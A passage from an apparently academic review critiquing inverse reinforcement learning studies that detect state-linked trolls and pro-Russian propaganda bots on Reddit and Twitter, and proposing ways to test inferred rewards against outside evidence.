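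The tuning results also suggest that inferred rewards help a classifier most when they reproduce the account's observed behaviour most closely, which counting does by definition. With the slowest learning rate and no penalties, the score for inverse reinforcement learning rose from 89.3% after 500 rounds of training to 93.2% after 1,500. At 1,500 rounds, the strongest penalties reduced it to 85.8%. Longer training brings the predicted behaviour closer to the log, while penalties generally keep it further away.

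Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 often made almost no difference. With one group of settings, the score went from 93.9% to 93.7%. A researcher can evidently detect trolls without knowing how far ahead an account plans, but needs to know this to interpret the reward. A discount factor chosen because it separates trolls from other users is not evidence of how far ahead anyone plans.

Every run also reuses the same 99 troll accounts, so the 75 scores from 25 runs and three test groups are little help in estimating how much the results would vary with different trolls. If a classifier catches 94% of 99 accounts, the margin of error is about five percentage points, however many times the researchers replace the ordinary users. Even that margin assumes the 99 accounts are independent. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), an investigation by a group that tracks disinformation, found that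 many of the highest-scoring accounts shared similar or identical stories about police violence. Some may have had the same operators. If a classifier trains on one of an operator's accounts and is tested on another, its task is easier than detecting an account run by someone new.

The choice of ordinary users matters too, particularly for the three-step result. Schneider and colleagues' data start in January 2015. The state-linked accounts mostly opened after that, so their first three recorded steps are usually their first three on Reddit. Many of the ordinary users had probably joined earlier, so their first recorded steps would be those of experienced members. The comparison may therefore be partly between newcomers and regulars. Schneider and colleagues argue that newcomers tend to avoid opening threads, which would make the state-linked accounts' behaviour even more unusual, but a comparison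 with ordinary accounts of the same age would settle whether experience affects the result.

The ordinary users also came from 15 communities, mainly ones about news, politics, rights and identity, and many were among the most active members. Opening threads made up 4.9% of their behaviour. Of the 99 state-linked accounts, 50 mostly opened threads, 31 mostly commented on opening posts, and the other 18 behaved more like ordinary users. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 21% of users were Thread Creators or Root Only users, ordinary people with habits similar to those of the first two groups. A detector tested mainly on people who like to argue might therefore wrongly flag many ordinary users who like to share links.

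Real platforms also contain far more ordinary users than trolls, whereas the experiment had equal numbers. At ten steps, inverse reinforcement learning wrongly flagged 10.2% of ordinary users and caught 89.4% of trolls. At those rates, it would flag about 1,218 ordinary users and 89 trolls in the whole pool, so only one flagged account in 15 would be a troll. Even with a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag about 600 ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues recommend combining behaviour with text and sending uncertain cases to human analysts instead of punishing accounts automatically, which seems right.

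### Are the labels correct?

All these scores measure agreement with an existing list of trolls. The Twitter studies used a list published by the US Congress, and Schneider and colleagues used Reddit's list of 944 suspicious accounts from April 2018. DFRLab reports that 662 of these had a "karma" score of zero, meaning no net gain from other users' votes, and describes them as largely inactive. Once researchers remove inactive accounts, those left are therefore a small and unusual part of the operation.

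Some labels were wrong. Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018) reports that Reddit removed four accounts from the list within a week and restored them. Three belonged to a Russian user interested in digital art, who had posted about a video game and growing roses. The fourth belonged to an American living in Georgia who had warned Twitter in 2014 about a hoax that journalists later traced to the Internet Research Agency. Twitter had also wrongly banned him, and it restricted his account again after Reddit published its list.

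Schneider and colleagues say they started from 944 names, the length of the list before Reddit corrected four errors in it. Those errors may be concentrated among the 99 accounts the researchers kept, because real people's accounts are more likely to be active than abandoned fakes are. If all four accounts passed the activity filter, they would make up 4% of the supposed trolls, compared with about 0.4% of the full list.

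For three of the 99 accounts, the classifiers' predictions consistently differed from the labels. One of these accounts devoted 77.5% of its actions to replies and only 4.1% to opening threads. Schneider and colleagues read the accounts' posts and found no clear sign of state influence. They suggest that Reddit may have made a mistake or relied on private evidence such as IP addresses, or that trolls used these accounts in their personal lives. For such accounts, a prediction that contradicts the label may be correct.

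Trolls that Reddit missed are harder to find than innocent people it listed by mistake. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's methods may favour tactics that are easy to detect automatically. If Reddit found accounts partly because they opened many threads in bursts, a classifier that looks for such bursts will score well by reproducing Reddit's method. Operatives who behaved like ordinary users may still be in the ordinary group, where classifying them as ordinary counts as correct.

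### Other operations

Luceri et al. and Schneider et al. studied the same organisation on two platforms, so their classifiers may have learned only what one office in St Petersburg asked its employees to do, rather than what state-linked accounts do in general. Luceri et al. acknowledge that their data cover a single political event and that validating the method would require data on trolls with other origins and purposes.

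Ezzeddine and colleagues partly tested this by comparing 400 ordinary users with 145 accounts that had discussed the 2020 US election and that Twitter had linked to state operations, most often from Iran, Cuba and Uganda. The AUC fell to 80.1% for the LSTM and 81.8% for inverse reinforcement learning. (These figures follow the paper's table; in its text, the LSTM has the higher one.) The LSTM had higher accuracy, however, at 79.5% against 75.6%. With 145 state-linked accounts, neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

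The lower scores suggest that behaviour can still help find a more varied set of accounts, but less reliably. Ezzeddine and colleagues appear to have retrained the classifiers on the new accounts, so the test does not show that a detector trained on one operation can recognise another. A platform facing an unfamiliar operation has no labelled accounts from it to retrain on.

Other kinds of detector do badly in that situation. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested detectors that used the text of posts, the way posts spread, or both. The mean F1 score was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the detectors were trained and tested on the same state actor, but between 0.52 and 0.55 when they were tested on a different one. A high score on one operation can therefore be a very poor guide to the next. These detectors didn't use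 inferred rewards, so we can't tell from this result how far a reward-based detector's score would fall.

Rewards also have their best chance of beating counts when a detector is applied to a new operation. Suppose two operations share a goal but have different audiences, one that reshares angry posts and one that reshares jokes. Their policies will differ, so a detector trained on the first operation's counts may miss the second. If a researcher could recover the shared goal, a detector based on it might find both. Researchers could test this by training one classifier on rewards and another on counts from the same Russian accounts, then trying both on Iranian accounts without retraining. The rewards would have to be close to the accounts' real goals to transfer in this way, whereas a detector that only has to recognise more accounts from the same operation can succeed with almost any consistent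 summary of their habits.

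## What did the study of pro-Russian propaganda find, and do its conclusions follow?

Geissler and Feuerriegel studied accounts that used pro-Russian hashtags after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and used inferred rewards to explain what those accounts were doing. Unlike the detection studies, they had no list of accounts that a platform or government had linked to Russia to start from.

### From 132,131 accounts to 71 bots

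Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2023) collected the data for *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*. They searched Twitter for four hashtags, including #IStandWithPutin and #IStandWithRussia, from February to July 2022. They then removed messages that also contained an anti-Russian hashtag, such as #StopPutinNow, and messages from 44 Western news outlets. This left 349,455 messages from 132,131 accounts, the same totals as in the version of the propaganda study published in 2024. About 72% of the messages were retweets. Two thirds of the messages date from 2 to 4 March, around the United Nations vote to deplore the invasion.

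Geissler and Feuerriegel included only accounts with at least five messages and five responses, which left 1,054 accounts (0.8%). They used Botometer, which scores how automated an account looks from 0 to 1, and counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots. Botometer returned scores for 642 of the accounts, and 11.05% of those counted as bots, so the study compares about 71 bots with 571 humans.

The 71 bots that passed the filter are unusual. In the full dataset, about 16,750 accounts were bots, or 20.28% of those with scores. Only 0.4% of these bots passed, half the rate for humans, probably because most never got the five responses required. Geissler and colleagues found that humans rarely retweeted bots. The 71 are therefore the bots that people paid attention to, and the rest may behave quite differently.

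The loss of the 412 accounts without a score is also worrying. Geissler and colleagues attribute the missing scores to Twitter's content moderation, which suggests that Twitter had suspended many of these accounts. If so, the comparison of bots and humans leaves out some of the accounts with the best independent evidence of manipulation.

### The findings

Across the whole sample, acting after a reshare had the highest rewards, whatever the action. When Geissler and Feuerriegel broke the rewards down into weights, they found large weights on posting new content, resharing other people's content and being reshared. The weights on replying, receiving support and receiving opposition were minor.

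Bots and humans both had high rewards for acting after a reshare, but bots also had high rewards for posting and resharing in every other state. Bots had higher rewards for acting after supportive replies, while humans had higher rewards for acting after opposing ones. Geissler and Feuerriegel take these results to suggest that bots "seek to drive virality" while humans "tend to engage in critical discussions".

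The study has no comparison group of people who weren't spreading propaganda, so we can't tell whether any of this behavior is peculiar to propagandists. Perhaps most Twitter users keep posting after a reshare. Geissler and colleagues had also collected 9.8 million messages with pro-Ukrainian hashtags from the same six months, which could have provided a comparison. Running the same analysis on the accounts that posted them would show whether supporters of Ukraine look any less "strategic".

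Bots and trolls also differ less than one might expect. The trolls that Luceri and colleagues studied were people, but their weights differed from those of ordinary users in much the same way as the bots' weights differ from those of humans in this study. The pattern may therefore be a sign that an account posts a lot, whether a person or a program runs it.

### Support, opposition and very few replies

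The contrast between supporting and opposing replies is the most interesting result, and it is also the one with the least behind it.

With groups of 71 and 571 accounts, the difference between two average rewards has a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation, if rewards vary equally in both groups. The claim about replies requires comparing the difference between support and opposition in bots with the same difference in humans, which is usually noisier. Geissler and Feuerriegel plot standard errors for all 16 rewards but report no test of this comparison.

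The number of replies is a tighter limit. Pro-Russian tweets in the full dataset received an average of 3.38 retweets and 1.16 replies, or about one reply for every three retweets. The average account in the smaller sample received 12 retweets, so at the same ratio it would have received about four replies. The stance classifier labelled only a quarter of replies as supporting, which makes roughly one supporting reply per account and about 70 for all the bots together. This estimate is crude, and mentions would add to it, but many accounts probably never received a supporting reply. The data can't show how those accounts respond to support, so the software would have to rely on its starting values or on assumptions about what they would have done.

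Suppose the 71 bots received 71 supporting replies and 213 opposing ones, and acted after about 30% of them. The difference between how often they acted after supporting replies and after opposing ones would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even if every label were correct.

The training data counted neutral replies as opposing, which is a particular problem here. If someone answers "Where did you read that?", the model counts it as responding to an opposing reply. People answer questions more often than programs do, so humans could appear to seek out opponents when they are only politely answering questions.

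The additive formula is another obstacle, because a higher reward after a supporting reply would mean that support is rewarding to a bot, without implying that it gives the bot more reason to act.

The published weights don't fully match this interpretation either. The weight on supporting replies was similar for bots and humans, and only the weight on opposing replies was clearly larger for humans. Taken at face value, this means that supporting replies are no more rewarding for bots than for humans.

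If the code instead estimated 16 separate rewards, a difference between them could concern acting. But the study would then have to compare acting with doing nothing after each kind of reply, not tweeting after support with tweeting after opposition.

The formula may also have shaped the main results. An additive reward can produce only two kinds of pattern, one in which a state raises the reward for every action and one in which an action has a higher reward in every state. Geissler and Feuerriegel emphasise both kinds. They report high rewards for any action after a reshare, and high rewards for bots to post and reshare in all states. Real accounts may behave this way, but if the code followed the formula, the results would have taken this form however the accounts behaved.

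### Who is a bot?

Geissler and colleagues checked Botometer against a second classifier, Bot Sentinel, on the 2,661 accounts with enough messages for both. The two agreed on 61.93% of accounts. Botometer flagged 25.29% as bots and Bot Sentinel flagged 26.53%. Geissler and colleagues conclude from the similar totals that Botometer measures the share of bots accurately.

An agreement of 62% sounds moderate, but two classifiers that flagged accounts at random at these rates would agree almost as often:

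$$0.2529 \times 0.2653 + 0.7471 \times 0.7347 = 0.616$$

By our calculation, Bot Sentinel flagged about 27% of the 673 accounts that Botometer flagged, and about 26% of those that Botometer called human. Knowing how one classifier labeled an account is therefore almost no help in predicting how the other labeled it. Their similar totals aren't evidence of agreement, since two classifiers that flagged accounts at random, at the same rate, would also have similar totals.

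Geissler and colleagues say the tools disagree because Botometer looks for automation, while Bot Sentinel looks for inappropriate accounts of any kind, including trolls run by people. That explanation is fair, but it means Bot Sentinel can't show whether Botometer is right. The researchers also cite earlier tests in which Botometer had an AUC of 0.96, but it may not do as well on accounts from India, Nigeria and South Africa during a war.

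Random labelling errors would make bots and humans look more alike than they are, so they can't explain a difference between the groups, but errors related to behaviour could. Botometer scores accounts partly on features of the account itself. If constant posting and resharing raise the score, then the finding that bots post and reshare in every situation partly reflects how Botometer classifies accounts.

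### The robustness checks

Geissler and Feuerriegel repeated the analysis with several changes.

| What they changed | What they report |
|---|---|
| Bot Sentinel's labels in place of Botometer's | Both groups still act after reshares; bots have higher rewards for resharing, and humans slightly higher ones for replying |
| Stricter cut-offs for support (above 0.7) and opposition (below 0.3) | Humans still rely on reshares; bots still favour supporting replies |
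| Minimum history of 3, 5 or 10 | Similar results, but unstable estimates at 3 and far fewer data at 10 |
| Discount factor between 0.7 and 0.9 | Consistent results |

These sensible checks make it less likely that one arbitrary setting produced the results. They are less reassuring about the contrast between support and opposition. The summary of the Bot Sentinel check doesn't mention that contrast, and the summary of the stricter cut-offs mentions only the bots' half of it. Stricter cut-offs also wouldn't remove neutral replies that the classifier confidently labels as opposing.

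The Bot Sentinel check is also hard to interpret. The two classifiers pick out almost unrelated sets of accounts, so a result that appears under both may be true of everyone in the sample. The finding about acting after a reshare is robust, but it is probably a result of this kind and so doesn't show how bots differ from humans.

All four checks reuse the same accounts, so they can't show whether the rewards inferred from another set of bots would be similar. They also can't test what the rewards mean.

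### A hashtag is not a campaign

Geissler and Feuerriegel call everyone in the sample a propagandist. There is good reason to think somebody was manipulating these hashtags. In *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022), DFRLab traced engagement with one of them to a suspicious network of accounts, many of which had joined Twitter on the day of the invasion. The Hill's *Twitter bans accounts that promoted #IStandWithPutin for ‘coordinated inauthentic behavior’* reports that Twitter banned more than 100 accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". A week later, the researcher Timothy Graham found a large network still promoting the same messages, according to Campbell's *Twitter is being manipulated with pro-Russia messaging* (2022).

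But this doesn't show that any particular user of the hashtag belonged to a campaign, or that there was only one campaign. Engadget's *Twitter actioned over 50,000 pieces of misleading Ukraine content* reports that Twitter removed roughly 75,000 accounts for inauthentic behaviour and spam, including some behind #IStandWithPutin. Twitter found a wide range of actors manipulating it, including people running fundraising scams, and did not blame a single government.

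CASM Technology, a British company that analyses social media, gives the most detailed picture of these users in *#IStandWithRussia #IStandWithPutin*. It took 9,907 accounts that had used either hashtag at least five times in their latest 200 posts and grouped them by the language of those posts. One group of 1,128 accounts looked like spam. These accounts had a median of seven followers and reshared about four times as often as they wrote their own posts, and 28% of them had joined Twitter in 2022. CASM Technology saw signs of more genuine support in another group, mostly South African, which had a median of 241 followers and wrote twice as often as it reshared.

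Accounts in three further groups, mostly Indian and South Asian, also posted often about unrelated subjects and later moved on to promoting a film about Kashmir. CASM Technology suggests that they may have been "paid-to-engage" services, which sell reshares and followers to anyone. It warns that "any number of different underlying motivations can manifest as the same behaviour", a problem that inverse reinforcement learning also faces.

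Human checks of the dataset tested only what messages said. Crowdworkers read 50 messages that the filters had kept and 50 that they had removed. Their agreement with the filters was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.7 after leaving out messages they found neutral or unclear. Even perfect agreement would show only that a message supported Russia, and ordinary people who admire Putin can write such messages too. Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023), including Geissler and Feuerriegel, warn in *HQP* that propaganda datasets with weak labels can be noisy and even incorrect. The same objection seems to apply to labelling people as propagandists by their hashtags.

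### Other ways to get the same difference

Suppose the difference between bots and humans is real. Virality and critical discussion are still only one explanation of it.

Some bots may be reacting to the pro-Russian hashtags in supporting replies, not to the support itself. If so, they should respond just as readily to a critic who uses the same hashtags sarcastically.

Or the bots may have been for hire. A service that sells reshares is paid regardless of who replies, so it would reshare its customers' content in every state, which fits the high rewards for resharing. "Propagandist" would then be a misleading description of the account's owner, who might also have promoted phones or films.

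A third possibility is that bots and humans had different audiences. Bots made up 24.2% of the accounts in India and 10.2% of those in South Africa, and accounts in each country mostly retweeted others from the same country. If Indian users received friendlier replies, for example, bots would on average receive friendlier replies than humans, which could give the two groups different rewards even if they behaved identically. Comparing bots and humans within one country would reduce this problem, but with 71 bots in total, each country would have very few.

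Timing could explain the most robust finding, that accounts act after reshares. Many reshares arrive within minutes, while the account's owner is probably still online, but a critic may reply the next morning. An owner who has just logged off will then seem to respond to reshares and ignore replies. The problem is worse than usual here because interest in the hashtags collapsed after 4 March, so late replies reached people who had lost interest. The model counts events rather than hours, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a wish for attention.

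### What the claims mean

The propaganda study makes claims about strategy in all four senses, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | Sense of "strategy" | Support from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tend to act after a reshare | Policy | Plausible for this sample |
| Bots post and reshare whatever the response | Policy | Plausible for resharing, less clear for posting |
| Bots act more after support, humans after opposition | Policy | Weak |
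| Bots seek virality; humans seek discussion | Goal | Not established |
| Humans elicit reshares to make content go viral | Plan based on expected reactions | Not established |
| Bots and humans coordinate | Plan shared by a group | Not tested |

The claims about policy are the safest, and one could check them all by counting. Geissler and colleagues had already published counts that bear on the claim about bots' activity. Bots were 20.28% of accounts and wrote 20.82% of original tweets, but they made 25.72% of retweets. So in the full dataset, bots retweeted more per account than other users did and posted original tweets at about the same rate. These counts are simpler evidence than the rewards, and they cover thousands of bots.

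Such totals can't show how propagandists react to support and opposition, which is why Geissler and Feuerriegel model sequences. But four percentages could show this, namely how often bots and humans each act after a supporting reply and after an opposing one. These percentages would also prevent a confusion in the paper's summary, where Geissler and Feuerriegel write that opposing messages mainly elicit responses from humans. Humans are 89% of the sample, so most responses to any kind of message would come from humans even if bots behaved exactly like them.

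The model's states contain too little information to support the claims about goals. Geissler and Feuerriegel suggest that bots may be used to push hashtags into Twitter's trending topics, which is plausible, but no state records whether a hashtag is trending. A bot used for that purpose should post the hashtag whether or not anybody replies. That would explain why bots have high rewards for posting and resharing in every state, but not why they would respond more to supporters.

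The evidence for "critical discussion" has a similar gap. The model counts a person as acting after opposition whether they answer an opposing reply with an insult or post an unrelated tweet. Geissler and Feuerriegel read a selection of the replies that propagandists received and found that opposing ones often described the invasion as a crime. They would also need to read what the humans wrote back to find out whether they were discussing anything.

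The study found that humans have high rewards for acting after a reshare. This doesn't support the claim that they "strategically elicit" reshares, because an account has to act before a reshare to elicit it. The weight on being reshared is more relevant, since it is supposed to measure how much an account values the attention, but small changes in the estimated audience can flip its sign. Better evidence would be that people changed what they posted when a different kind of post began to attract more reshares.

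Separate models of each account can't show whether the bots support one another, and the retweets give mixed evidence of coordination. Geissler and colleagues found that bots mainly retweeted humans and rarely other bots, but that they retweeted each other unusually quickly when they did. Those fast retweets are a more direct sign of coordination than anything in the inferred rewards, and they come from a descriptive analysis of who retweeted whom and when.

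## How can an inferred reward be tested against outside evidence?

Researchers need evidence from outside the log to test whether an inferred reward matches anything an account's owner wants. They could change the feedback people get, simulate accounts with rewards they chose, watch what happens when a platform changes, or find out what instructions people received.

### Does feedback change what people post?

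Many of the rewards in earlier sections assume that people care how others react, which is hard to confirm from a log. As Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) point out in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, active users with good material get more likes and retweets, so their activity may be causing the engagement rather than the reverse.

In an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, Twitter showed the tweets of a randomly chosen group more often and more prominently for two weeks, which brought those users more engagement. One extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. Users also wrote more tweets. For the most responsive 1%, one extra engagement added at least 2.12 minutes on Twitter, about 19 times the median. Because responses vary this much, an average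 reward for a group of accounts may describe few of its members.

Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, ran a smaller experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Among 12,182 users, Jiang gave a random group one anonymous upvote each on a recent answer. The upvote made them about 15% more likely to answer again, and the difference lasted at least four months. More attention seems to have a larger effect. Srinivasan (2023) found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after a post went viral.

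So feedback changes behaviour, at least for some people, but this doesn't prove that they post in order to get it. For example, a notification may bring someone back to Twitter, where they see something else and reply to it.

Das and Lavoie tried to measure which kinds of feedback matter by modelling how Reddit users choose communities. Each user has a *propensity* for every community and picks communities in proportion to these numbers. After each contribution, the model adds a reward to the propensity of the chosen community:

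$$R = A \cdot \text{votes} + B \cdot \text{replies} + C_{\text{type}}$$

Votes and replies are each scored from 0 to 1 by how the contribution ranks among all the others. $C$ depends only on whether the user opened a thread, commented on an opening post or answered another comment. If a user's propensities for two communities are 3 and 1, a reward of 1 in the second makes them 3 and 2, which raises the chance of choosing the second again from 25% to 40%. The full model also gives old experience less weight over time and returns about a third of each reward to the user's initial preferences.

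Das and Lavoie fitted the model to 174,783 contributions by 1,696 users across 7,037 communities. Votes mattered more than replies, perhaps because replies can be hostile. $C$ was surprisingly large, which means that posting in a community made a return more likely whatever the feedback. Das and Lavoie ask whether contributing changes people's habits or reveals a change that has already happened. They lean towards the first but say the question is extremely difficult to answer.

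Users in this model repeat what was rewarded before. They don't need to expect anything, unlike users in most inverse reinforcement learning models, who plan ahead. Someone can therefore be very sensitive to feedback without having a strategy, in the sense of a plan based on expected reactions.

### Enjoyment or image?

In *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, Toubia and Stephen asked why people with nothing to sell post on Twitter. They considered two motives, enjoying telling people things and caring about one's image, and measured image by the number of followers. Enjoyment should grow with the audience, so gaining followers should make people post more. But if someone posts to attract followers, and each new follower matters less than the last, gaining followers without effort should make that person post less.

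In 2009, researchers picked 100 people at random from 1,355 active users and gave each of them about 100 extra followers over 50 days, using realistic fake accounts they had built. The other 1,255 users served as controls. Afterwards, 40.8% of the treated users posted more often than before, compared with 34.2% of the controls. Chance could easily explain that gap. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take two equal groups of roughly 800 users each.

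The results look more interesting when divided by the number of followers people had at the start.

| Followers at the start | Treated users who posted more | Controls who posted more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 29% | 21% |
| 13–26 | 63% | 35% |
| 27–61 | 56% | 37% |
| 62–245 | 20% | 45% |
| 246 or more | 40% | 38% |

Toubia and Stephen conclude that enjoyment dominates in the second row and image in the fourth. Both differences are significant by the usual standard, but neither would meet the stricter standard appropriate for five comparisons, and each row contains only about 20 treated users.

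They then estimated a utility function for each treated user, with the same exponential rule for choices as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

$$u = \theta_1(1+s)^{\theta_2} + p\,\theta_3(1+s)^{\theta_4} + \theta_5\, n + \theta_6\, p$$

Here $s$ is the number of followers, $p$ is 1 on days when the user posts, and $n$ is 1 on days when the user follows someone new. The first term represents image and the second enjoyment. The last two are penalties for following and posting. With the average parameter estimates, going from 20 followers to 120 raises the enjoyment of a post from 1.5 to 2.5, while the daily value of one more follower falls from 0.013 to 0.004.

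They estimate that enjoyment makes up only about 25% of the average user's utility. The image term adds utility every day whether or not the user posts, so the other 75% doesn't measure how much posting image explains. Their prediction of what would happen if posting no longer attracted followers is a better guide to that. Posting frequency would fall by 0.05 on average, which they describe as about 5%. If this is a drop in the share of days on which people post, as their calculation suggests, it is about a fifth of all posting, since people in the model post on 26% of days.

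The experiment is better evidence than a log because it gave extra followers to randomly chosen users. In a log, someone who gains followers and posts more may have gained the followers by posting more, or may have taken up a new subject that both attracts followers and gives them more to say. Random assignment rules out both explanations.

The fake-follower experiment doesn't remove the ambiguity between rewards, because it put people in a new state without changing what posting led to. Someone who doesn't care about image but becomes shy in front of a larger audience would also post less. Toubia and Stephen consider this unlikely, because users in the fourth row already had about 125 followers on average and weren't talking only to close friends. They may be right, but their formula requires that enjoyment never falls as the audience grows, which rules out shyness in advance. To separate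 the two motives without that assumption, a researcher would have to change whether posting attracts followers. If posting stopped attracting them, an image-seeker would post less, while a shy user would post as much as before.

Jiang separated motives in another way, using the reputation thresholds at which Stack Overflow users gain privileges such as editing rights. An upvote brings some users closer to the next threshold and pushes others just past one, which leaves them further from the next. Both groups became more likely to answer again, and the effect was slightly larger for those who had moved closer. Privileges therefore can't be the only motive. In simulations based on Jiang's fitted model, the share of people willing to contribute fell to 84% of its normal level when privileges had no value and to 26% when "social motivation" was removed. But that category includes status, altruism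 and the satisfaction of helping, so we can't use the 26% to estimate how many people want attention.

### Accounts with known rewards

The easiest test of an inferred reward uses simulated accounts. A researcher chooses some rewards, works out how accounts with those rewards would behave, and generates logs with the same encoding and lengths as the real ones. If the method is sound, it should recover the chosen rewards.

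The example account from earlier sections shows how a method could fail. It posts 80% of the time after a reshare and 40% of the time when nobody has responded. Suppose we simulate it with the reward $v = 10$, under which it dislikes posting but strongly wants reshares. After a reshare, its immediate reward for posting is 0.41 *lower* than for silence. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starting with every reward at zero, instead infers a reward for posting that is 1.33 *higher* than for silence, and a longer log wouldn't correct the error.

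If we had simulated the account with $v = 0.3$, the method would have passed by coincidence, because 0.3 is the value it returns for this behaviour. A researcher who simulates only the kinds of reward the method tends to return therefore learns very little. The simulations should include the explanations a critic would suggest, such as an employee who has a quota and ignores all feedback.

Simulations should also include groups whose rewards don't differ. For the propaganda study, a researcher could simulate 71 bots and 571 humans with identical rewards, but give the bots a friendlier audience, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the method often reported that bots prefer supporters and humans prefer opponents, the same finding in real data would be weak evidence about what either group wants.

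Passing a recovery test shows that the encoding and the amount of data are good enough if people decide the way the simulation assumes, which real people may not. Failing is more informative, because a method that gets the wrong answer under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on real accounts.

Das and Lavoie ran part of a recovery test on a simulated dataset about the size of their real one, with similar parameters. Their algorithm predicted users' next choices almost as well as the true probabilities did, which shows that it recovered the policy. They don't report whether it also recovered the weights on votes and replies, and two different sets of weights might predict choices about equally well. The Twitter studies of trolls and propaganda don't appear to include any recovery test.

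### Predicting what happens after a change

An inferred reward is supposed to predict what an account would do under new conditions, so the most direct test is to predict its behaviour after a change and compare the prediction with what it does. If posting stopped making reshares more likely, the example account would post less if it wanted reshares, more if it disliked them and just as often if it didn't care. The empirical policy predicts no change, since counting gives us no reason to expect one. An inferred reward passes only if it predicts the account's behaviour better than this. Researchers would have to record the prediction in advance, because they can usually find some reward that fits the behaviour afterwards.

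Passing the test would be strong evidence for the inferred reward, particularly if the reward predicted a large change that nobody would have guessed from the counts. But it would not prove that the account's owner had that goal, because a manager might have noticed the fall in reshares and told the employee to post less.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The owner may not have noticed the change or may still be learning about it, or the change may have altered the owner's goals. The researcher's estimate of how the audience reacts under the new conditions may also be wrong. One precaution is to measure the audience's new reactions in the first weeks after the change and test the prediction only on later weeks.

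None of the social media studies discussed here has run this test, although several came close. Toubia and Stephen fitted their utility functions to the whole period, but they could have fitted them to the 56 days before the fake followers began to arrive and then predicted posting in the 54 days after the last one arrived. Their prediction of what would happen if posting stopped attracting followers is also untested. Jiang predicts that giving every high-quality answer an extra upvote would raise contributions by 25%, and Stack Overflow could test this by trying it.

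Das and Lavoie predicted how a whole community would develop by simulating 100 users choosing among four communities, one of them unpopular. They added "seed" users who posted only in the unpopular community and voted for everything new there. In the simulation, a few seed users who stayed for a long time could make the community self-sustaining, but even a large number had little chance of doing so in a short time. Anyone starting a new forum could test this prediction. The result would also matter for propaganda, because an influence operation could use fake accounts in the same way.

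The Twitter experiment by Mummalaneni and colleagues would have been a nearly ideal setting for this test, because the boost changed how much engagement a tweet was likely to bring. A researcher could have inferred each user's reward from activity before the boost, then checked whether the users who appeared to value engagement most responded most strongly to getting more of it. The sample would need to be large, because most people hardly responded. It would also need to include irregular users, because the strongest responders used Twitter less regularly than average, though they had more followers. A minimum-activity rule might exclude many of them.

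Researchers can't easily run experiments on covert accounts, but they could look for posts that became popular by chance. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) compares ordinary Reddit users whose posts received many upvotes or an award with users who wrote similar posts that didn't. Researchers could make a similar comparison when a state-linked account's post unexpectedly becomes popular, provided the operation didn't arrange the reshares itself.

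### New data under the same conditions

A less demanding test is to infer a reward from only the beginning of each log and use it to predict the rest. The minimum standard should be the empirical policy, with a small number added to every count to avoid zero probabilities.

If conditions stay the same and the log is long, no reward can predict behaviour much better than the empirical policy, because both describe the same habits. An inferred reward can predict worse if its formula is too simple. The earlier reward, with one weight for being reshared and another for posting, predicted that the example account posts 47.8% of the time in both states. Over 100 new steps, the true rates of 80% and 40% would typically make the account's behaviour about 200 times as likely as that prediction does.

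With a short log, the simpler reward may do better on this test because it has fewer numbers to estimate. That would help someone who wants to predict behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the reward is the account's real motive. The log-policy reward only restates the counts, so it would do exactly as well as they do without revealing anything about what the account wants. The test can therefore give a reason to reject a reward or to keep considering it, but not to accept it as the motive.

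Das and Lavoie did compare their model with counting on held-out data. They predicted each user's last seven contributions, one at a time, and scored each prediction by

$$2g_i - \sum_j g_j^2$$

where $g_j$ is the predicted probability of community $j$ and $i$ is the one the user chose. A certain and correct prediction scores 1, and a certain but wrong one scores −1. Their model beat a count of each user's past choices. It also beat counts of only the 20 most recent choices, and a more sophisticated version that combined the 25 most recent with the overall popularity of each community. The difference from this last competitor was far too large to be due to chance, though no model scored much above 0.12, so users' next choices remained hard to predict.

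This is better evidence than most studies in this area offer, but it doesn't show that *feedback* improved the predictions. Unlike its competitors, the model uses votes and replies, and it also lets old choices fade gradually instead of dropping them after 20 or 25. The large value of $C$ means that much of the learning doesn't depend on feedback. Das and Lavoie don't report how well the model predicts with the weights on votes and replies set to zero. If it predicted equally well without them, the inferred reward would mostly describe habit.

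Yuan and colleagues compare inferred policies with random ones, which is a much lower standard. The detection studies compare rewards with counts only as a way to classify accounts, and a classifier can succeed even when the rewards don't help predict an account's next action.

### Instructions and interviews

For accounts that people run as a job, a researcher could compare the inferred reward with what the employer asked for. If a leaked memo showed that a troll farm began paying bonuses for page views in June, the inferred value of attention should rise at about that time. Whoever infers the rewards shouldn't see the memo first. The inferred rewards should also match the documents better than simple counts do, because counting comments would be enough to confirm some instructions, such as an order to post 50 comments a day.

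A match between the inferred reward and the employees' instructions would show that the reward reflects the task, though an employee's own goal may still be a salary. A mismatch might mean that the reward is wrong, or that employees ignored their instructions, as those who copied text from Wikipedia to fill a quota arguably did. Interviews can also mislead, because former employees who talk to journalists may be unusual, and people aren't always right about their own motives.

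None of the studies of trolls or propaganda compares the rewards it inferred for particular accounts with documents about those accounts. The test is easier for AI agents, because their instructions are in writing. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one kind of agent on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network that opened in January 2026 and on which only AI agents can post. The agent must read the 25 newest posts, find three that interest it, comment, upvote whatever it finds interesting, and follow any agent whose content it has upvoted several times. None of these rules mentions the feedback the agent itself receives, so if a researcher inferred from its log that it comments to attract replies, the instructions would be good reason to doubt that inference.

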